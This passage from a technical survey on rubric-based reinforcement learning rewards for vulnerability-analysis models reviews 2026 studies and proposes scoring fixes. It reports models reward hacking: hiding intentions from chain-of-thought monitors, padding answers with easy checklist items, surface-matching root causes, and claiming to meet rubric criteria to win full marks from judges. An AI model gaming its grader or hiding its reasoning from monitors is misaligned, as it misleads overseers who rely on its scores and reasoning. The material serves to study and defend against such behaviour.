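Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the written reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

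In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers deliberately applied the same kind of pressure. They had one model read another's reasoning for signs of reward hacking during programming tasks and made the result part of the reward. Light optimization produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with heavier optimization the agents learned to hide their intentions and continued to hack.

The judge for OpenVul's root-cause reward also reads the policy model's reasoning trace, so training influences what the model writes there. Unlike Google's penalty, which encouraged the model to leave something out, this reward encourages it to include the recorded cause. That should usually help, since the training is meant to teach the model to state the right cause.

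The trace may still become less useful as evidence of how the model reached its verdict. A model might associate `devm_kasprintf` with missing checks, predict a NULL pointer dereference, and only then write an argument for that verdict. The judge would give full credit because the explanation is sound. The earliest version of VULPO's reward had a related weakness, since a model could avoid the penalty for self-contradiction as easily by changing its reasoning to fit its answer as by changing its answer to fit its reasoning.

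Changing the code is a better way to test whether a model's stated reason is its real one than reading the trace. If it is, the model should stop reporting a missing check once a patch adds it. OpenVul's pairs of functions already allow this test, and its model failed it more often after reinforcement learning than before.

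## Changes to checklists, judges and scoring that have been tested

During 2026, several groups tested changes to the scoring rule, the criteria or the judge that were meant to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. Most worked on medical and scientific questions, and none used a vulnerability checklist. The surface match from the Linux driver, which attributes the bug to the device pointer and scores 0.6 under OpenVul's formula, is a useful test case for each change.

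### Scoring rules that limit compensation

Mahmoud and colleagues found that training on rubrics could raise scores while making answers worse, and they linked this to what the rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which gives each criterion a fixed share of the reward however hard it is to meet. In a medical rubric, the right decision about emergency care may earn as much as a reminder to stay hydrated. A small model can't reliably make the decision but can easily add the reminder, so it learns to make up the lost points with easy advice.

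The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. With a weighted-sum reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

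Two controls kept the criteria word for word and changed only the scoring. In the first, the researchers sorted the criteria into groups, and an answer earned a group's weight only if it met every criterion in that group. In the second, the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score, which is the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues had tested.

The paper's own method, protocol-level rubrics, also rewrites the criteria. Before training, a model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a medical protocol, such as ruling out dangerous causes and choosing tests. It turns each dimension into a short paragraph ending in a failure clause, a condition that cancels the dimension's credit whatever else the answer contains. Delaying urgent care is one example. If qᵢ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, then

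sₖ = Π qᵢ (over the criteria in dimension k)

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in dimension k. In practice the judge reads the paragraph and gives a single yes or no.

This greatly reduces the reward for meeting an easy criterion alone. Suppose a dimension has three equally weighted criteria and carries half of the rubric's total weight. The policy model meets the first criterion 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. If the criteria are independent, going from never meeting the third to always meeting it adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 to the expected reward, compared with about 0.17 under a weighted sum.

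Before training the model, the researchers also checked the reward's incentives. They edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | All criteria in a group must hold | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a checklist item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
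| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could score higher without its key advice if it mentioned one more item. The other two rules removed most of the reward for mentioning items. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score only slightly, perhaps because the untrained model's answers rarely completed the dimension that advice belonged to.

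The next table shows the results after training, averaged over three runs for each reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, all in a group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
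| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Combining the marks differently helped, but changing the weights or the answer length did not. The overall score did about as well as the protocol-level rubric and needs no rewriting. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another developer, also ranked both controls and the protocol-level rubric above the weighted sum, with the rubric slightly behind the controls.

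None of these rules brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The reward still sums the scores for each dimension, so extra material can still earn points, and answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800 even with protocol-level rubrics. Merging everything into one dimension removes this loophole, but about two thirds of the groups then received identical rewards, which gave GRPO no training signal.

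The controls were also less effective in science, where criteria often require a derivation rather than a mention. Protocol-level rubrics recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 appropriateness points lost in science, while neither control recovered more than 3.2. Explaining a software defect is closer to giving a derivation than a mention, so regrouping a vulnerability checklist alone might achieve less than the medical results suggest.

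Writing the dimensions takes about one model call per prompt, and the judge then returns fewer verdicts. The researchers did not measure how much compute the judge used during training.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for questions about images, with each criterion labelled essential or additional. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, however many additional criteria it satisfies. Models trained this way averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models trained on checkable final answers alone. The two methods differ in their criteria, judge and scoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

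### An untested version for the vulnerability checklist

In OpenVul's checklist, the evidence item is the easy criterion and the reasoning item is the critical one. One way to limit compensation is to pay for evidence only when the explanation is fully correct:

R = 0.4·r₁ + 1(r₁ > 0)·(0.4·r₃ + 0.2·r₂·1(r₃ = 1))

A stricter rule would also give −0.4 to any analysis of vulnerable code if its explanation is wrong. Nobody has tested either rule, and the figures below are illustrative and assume the marks are accurate.

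| Analysis of the vulnerable driver | OpenVul with the gate | Evidence needs a full explanation | A wrong explanation also cancels the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong type | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Right type and quotation, wrong explanation | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Right type and quotation, general explanation | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right type and full explanation, unexpected line | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
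| All three correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under the milder rule, a vague explanation with the right quotation no longer scores the same as a full explanation without it. Training is also less likely to reinforce surface matches. In a group of three wrong analyses, one surface match and four complete analyses, the surface match's advantage falls from +0.27 to zero.

But the match receives 0.4 for its type. If the other seven rollouts in the group are wrong, its advantage is still +2.65. The stricter rule gives all eight rollouts the same reward, so the policy model learns nothing from the match. Unlike the root-cause reward, it still separates full explanations from general ones.

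The stricter rule would suit only the vulnerable versions. If it also applied to fixed versions, an analysis that calls the code safe but gives a wrong reason would receive −0.4, the same as a false alarm, so the reward would do less to discourage false alarms by the policy model.

Neither rule needs extra judge calls, since the judge already marks all three items. A correct analysis that cites an unexpected line still loses 0.2 under both rules. The stricter rule also makes the reward depend more on the judge's mark for reasoning. If the judge gives the surface match partial credit for describing the "general issue", its reward rises from −0.4 to 0.6.

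### Dropping criteria at random

A policy model can also exploit a rubric because the same criteria apply at every step. Once it finds a cheap way to satisfy one of them, training keeps reinforcing that shortcut. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step and compute the reward from the rest:

reward = Σ mⱼwⱼcⱼ / Σ mⱼwⱼ

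Here mⱼ is 1 if criterion j is kept and 0 if it is dropped, wⱼ is its weight, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it. All rollouts for the same prompt share one selection, because GRPO could not fairly compare answers scored on different criteria. The judge still marks the full list in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, then scored the models' answers to separate test questions. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results without dropout and with dropout that removed about half the criteria.

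| Subject | Dropout | Best score from the stronger judge | Average score, steps 400–600 | Criteria that only the training judge credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout hardly changed the best score, but mainly slowed the decline afterwards. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

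Nearly every setting had only one training run, and the scores in the one exception varied enough between runs to call for caution. The 4-billion-parameter medical model was trained twice with 50% dropout, and the two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. It averaged 23.2% without dropout, so only the first run suggests a gain, of three points. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

A variant called block dropout removes similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same shortcut. If two copies are each dropped independently with a 50% chance, both disappear only 25% of the time, compared with 50% when they are dropped as a block. The reported gains over ordinary dropout range from 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from the same medical model and uses the later of two runs for each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary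 dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

As published, the method would have no effect on OpenVul, because it always keeps at least three criteria and OpenVul's checklist has only three. Without that limit, it could make surface matching worse, because a surface match would get the same reward as a complete analysis whenever the reasoning item was dropped. A safer version would drop only the evidence item. This would make quotation a less dependable source of credit, but naming the type would still earn 0.4. The researchers mention separate dropout rates for each criterion, including a rate of zero for essential ones, as a possible extension.

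### Attacking a checklist before training

Dropout leaves vague criteria as they are. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find them before the policy model does. Their system, RubricArmor, starts from criteria that a model writes for a prompt and then repeats two steps:

1. **Attack.** A model writes a bad answer designed to satisfy every criterion. The attack succeeds if one judge gives the answer full marks and another confirms that it has a serious defect.
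2. **Repair.** A model revises the criteria to catch the defect. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

In a simple example, a question asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer is Paris. An answer that also says Paris is in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the city's location.

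In pairs of answers where one was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The gain depended on writing out bad answers intended to fool the rubric. The figure was 71.7% without written answers and 72.8% with written answers that weren't intended to fool the rubric. In reinforcement learning, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy model and benchmark.

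For the Linux driver, a vague reasoning item might read only "a pointer may be NULL when the driver uses it". An attacker could satisfy this item with the surface match, which identifies the wrong pointer. The repaired item would specify the unchecked result of `devm_kasprintf`, so the surface match would no longer earn reasoning credit.

The repair would not remove the 0.6 that the match earns for its type and quotation. RubricArmor counts an attack as successful only if it gets full marks, so it would not count a surface match that already fails the reasoning item. A version for vulnerability analysis would have to look for any bad analysis that gets a positive reward. The repairing model would also need to avoid facts missing from the policy model's input, like the `removed` flag in the keyboard driver.

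The attacks could require more model calls than the judging. A successful round uses about six calls, and the researchers allowed up to seven rounds. OpenVul's 15,594 samples would therefore need at most about 655,000 calls, compared with roughly 125,000 judge calls in one pass through the training data. The repaired checklists would be reusable in later passes and for other policy models.

### Using disagreement between judges

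How well even a precise criterion works depends on the judge that applies it. Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a stronger judge reduces undeserved credit. A second judge may catch some of the remaining errors. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B-Base against five different judges with the same rubrics. The choice of judge alone made a considerable difference to the model's HealthBench score, which rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339.

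They then combined two judges, each of which rated answers from 1 to 5. Their method reads the probabilities that a judge assigns to the five ratings, computes the average rating and its variance, and gives the judge a weight of

c = 1 / (1 + variance)

The weight is 1 when the judge's rating has no variance, and 0.2 when the rating is split evenly between 1 and 5, which gives a variance of 4.

The method also ignores rollouts on which the judges strongly disagree. If their ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the rating scale, the rollout receives the average reward of the others in its group, which makes its advantage zero. In medicine the threshold was 30%, or 1.2 points.

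| Judges | How the ratings combine | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the best single judge | – | 0.339 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Average, ignoring disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence, ignoring disagreements | 0.364 |

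A plain average did not beat the best single judge. Most of the benefit came from excluding rollouts on which the judges disagreed, although the effect was uneven. On a smaller test set, a threshold of 30% raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but a threshold of 35%, which excluded only 2% of rollouts, lowered it to 0.273. Excluding so few rollouts should not change the score that much, so differences between training runs may explain part of the results.

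GPT-4o-mini was also the evaluator on HealthBench, but the combined method still ranked first when GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from another family, evaluated the answers. On GPQA Diamond, which is scored without a judge, the combined method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant over five runs.

This filter helps with a wrong explanation that matches only on the surface if just one of the two judges accepts it. If one judge rates the explanation 4 and the other rates it 2, the gap is half the scale, so the explanation gets an advantage of zero. If both judges accept it, training reinforces it as before. The filter can also discard a correct explanation that only one judge rates highly.

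Filtering out rollouts on which two judges disagree would roughly double the number of judge calls. The two judges that Li and colleagues compared disagreed on less than a tenth of their trained models' answers, so a filter using those judges would probably exclude few rollouts.

### Asking the judge for evidence

Judges may also credit an answer for claiming to be correct. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found an extreme case while training a small model on science rubrics. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model described the steps a derivation would contain, stated that its response met the rubric's criteria, and received full marks. A model trained differently gave actual formulas and scored 0.648.

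By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers for claims like these. The researchers had the same judge, Qwen3-32B, regrade the flagged answers using a new prompt, with instructions to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it accepted. A separate check then removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

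| Marking of the same 4,096 answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.830 |
| New prompt | 0.422 |
| New prompt and check of the quotations | 0.404 |

The new prompt made most of the difference, and checking the quotations added little. The researchers did not test the instruction to ignore claims separately from the requirement to quote. They also tested the stricter judge only on finished answers and did not train a model against it. A policy model might learn to satisfy the new prompt too. Liu, Yu and colleagues described a known trick in their judge's instructions, but the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept rewarding it.

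Training before reinforcement learning also mattered. The model that learned to make these claims had first imitated complete answers from a larger model that saw the rubric and was told to maximize the score. Another model wrote its own answers while the larger model, which again saw the rubric, guided its choice of each word. After the same reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of this second model's answers, and the new prompt barely lowered its score. OpenVul also begins with imitation, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example analyses without seeing the reference item, so they are less likely to contain claims aimed at a judge.

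Quotations would do little against the surface match, because they show that certain words are present without showing that they are right. The judge could accurately quote the sentence that blames the device pointer and accept it as an explanation of a NULL pointer dereference. In a related prompt for their final evaluation, the researchers even told the judge not to treat ordinary mistakes as reward hacking. The method is useful against empty claims, such as "identified the root cause" in an analysis that never states the cause.

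### Hiding the answer from the judge

For criteria that have a definite answer, Yu and colleagues have a model extract the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. This prevents the model from copying the correct value when the response never gave it. Criteria that need interpretation still go to an ordinary judge, which sees a reference text but not the image.

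To test this, the researchers collected 1,000 normal responses and wrote 1,000 bad ones, including some that were plausible but wrong and some designed to fool the judge. The last three columns show how often bad responses received undeserved credit.

| Setup | Accuracy on normal responses | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Designed to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
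| Correct values visible to the model | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No comparison by a program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on normal responses was nearly the same in all three setups, so an audit of those responses alone would have missed the difference. The full method still gave plausible but wrong responses undeserved credit on 3.2% of the criteria that a program checked and 8.7% of those that needed interpretation.

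OpenVul gives its judge the expected type, line and cause along with the analysis, which may make the judge more likely to credit points that the analysis doesn't contain. Instead, an extractor could list the type and lines in the analysis, and a program could compare them with the checklist. That would make the evidence mark more reliable, but an analysis that matches only on the surface would still pass because its quotation is correct.

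For some defects, the extractor could also extract the cause as a value. In the Linux driver, it could answer "Which value does the code fail to check?" For the surface match, the answer would be the device pointer instead of the correct answer, the result of `devm_kasprintf`, so the surface match would fail. This idea is untested, and it would be harder to apply to the keyboard driver, where the defect depends on the order of events.

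The researchers first trained their judge on 18,251 examples labeled by several frontier models, which raised its accuracy per criterion from 71.7% to 95.0%. A vulnerability judge might need similar training.

### Running the code

One could also test an analysis by checking whether it leads to an input that triggers the vulnerability. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 344 documented vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The agent has to write a proof of concept, an input or program that makes the vulnerable code fail.

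A common rule accepts a proof of concept if it crashes the old version and not the patched one. Lee and colleagues found that such rules produce both false positives and false negatives. A crash may come from a different bug, so a crash alone can earn undeserved credit. Their evaluation found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8. A rule can also reject a valid proof of concept that reaches the same vulnerability by a path the patch does not cover, because the patched version still crashes.

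They therefore run each proof of concept on the vulnerable version, the patched version and the latest version, and a judge model decides whether the results point to the target vulnerability. Of the proofs of concept the judge accepted, 99.1% were valid, and it accepted 97.2% of the valid ones. The judge works from crash reports rather than the agent's description alone, so a persuasive but wrong explanation has less influence.

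Running a test would prevent credit for a superficial match that doesn't lead to a working trigger. To trigger the bug in the Linux driver, a test would have to make memory run out at the call to `devm_kasprintf`, but an analysis that blames the device pointer would lead to a test that targets the wrong place. A working trigger still doesn't prove that every part of an explanation is right, since an agent may find one by trial and error.

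This is impractical as the main reward for now because usable cases are hard to produce. Lee and colleagues got 103 from 450 V8 reports. The tasks are also too hard for small models. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, solved 58% of them, while GLM-5, an open-weight model much larger than Qwen3-4B, solved 13 of 344. A model of Qwen3-4B's size would probably fail in nearly every rollout and learn very little.

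Execution may be more useful for auditing a checklist reward. Researchers could give analyses that received full marks to a strong agent and measure whether the agent triggers the vulnerability more often with the analysis than without it. A few hundred cases would be enough to estimate how often full marks go to explanations that don't help.
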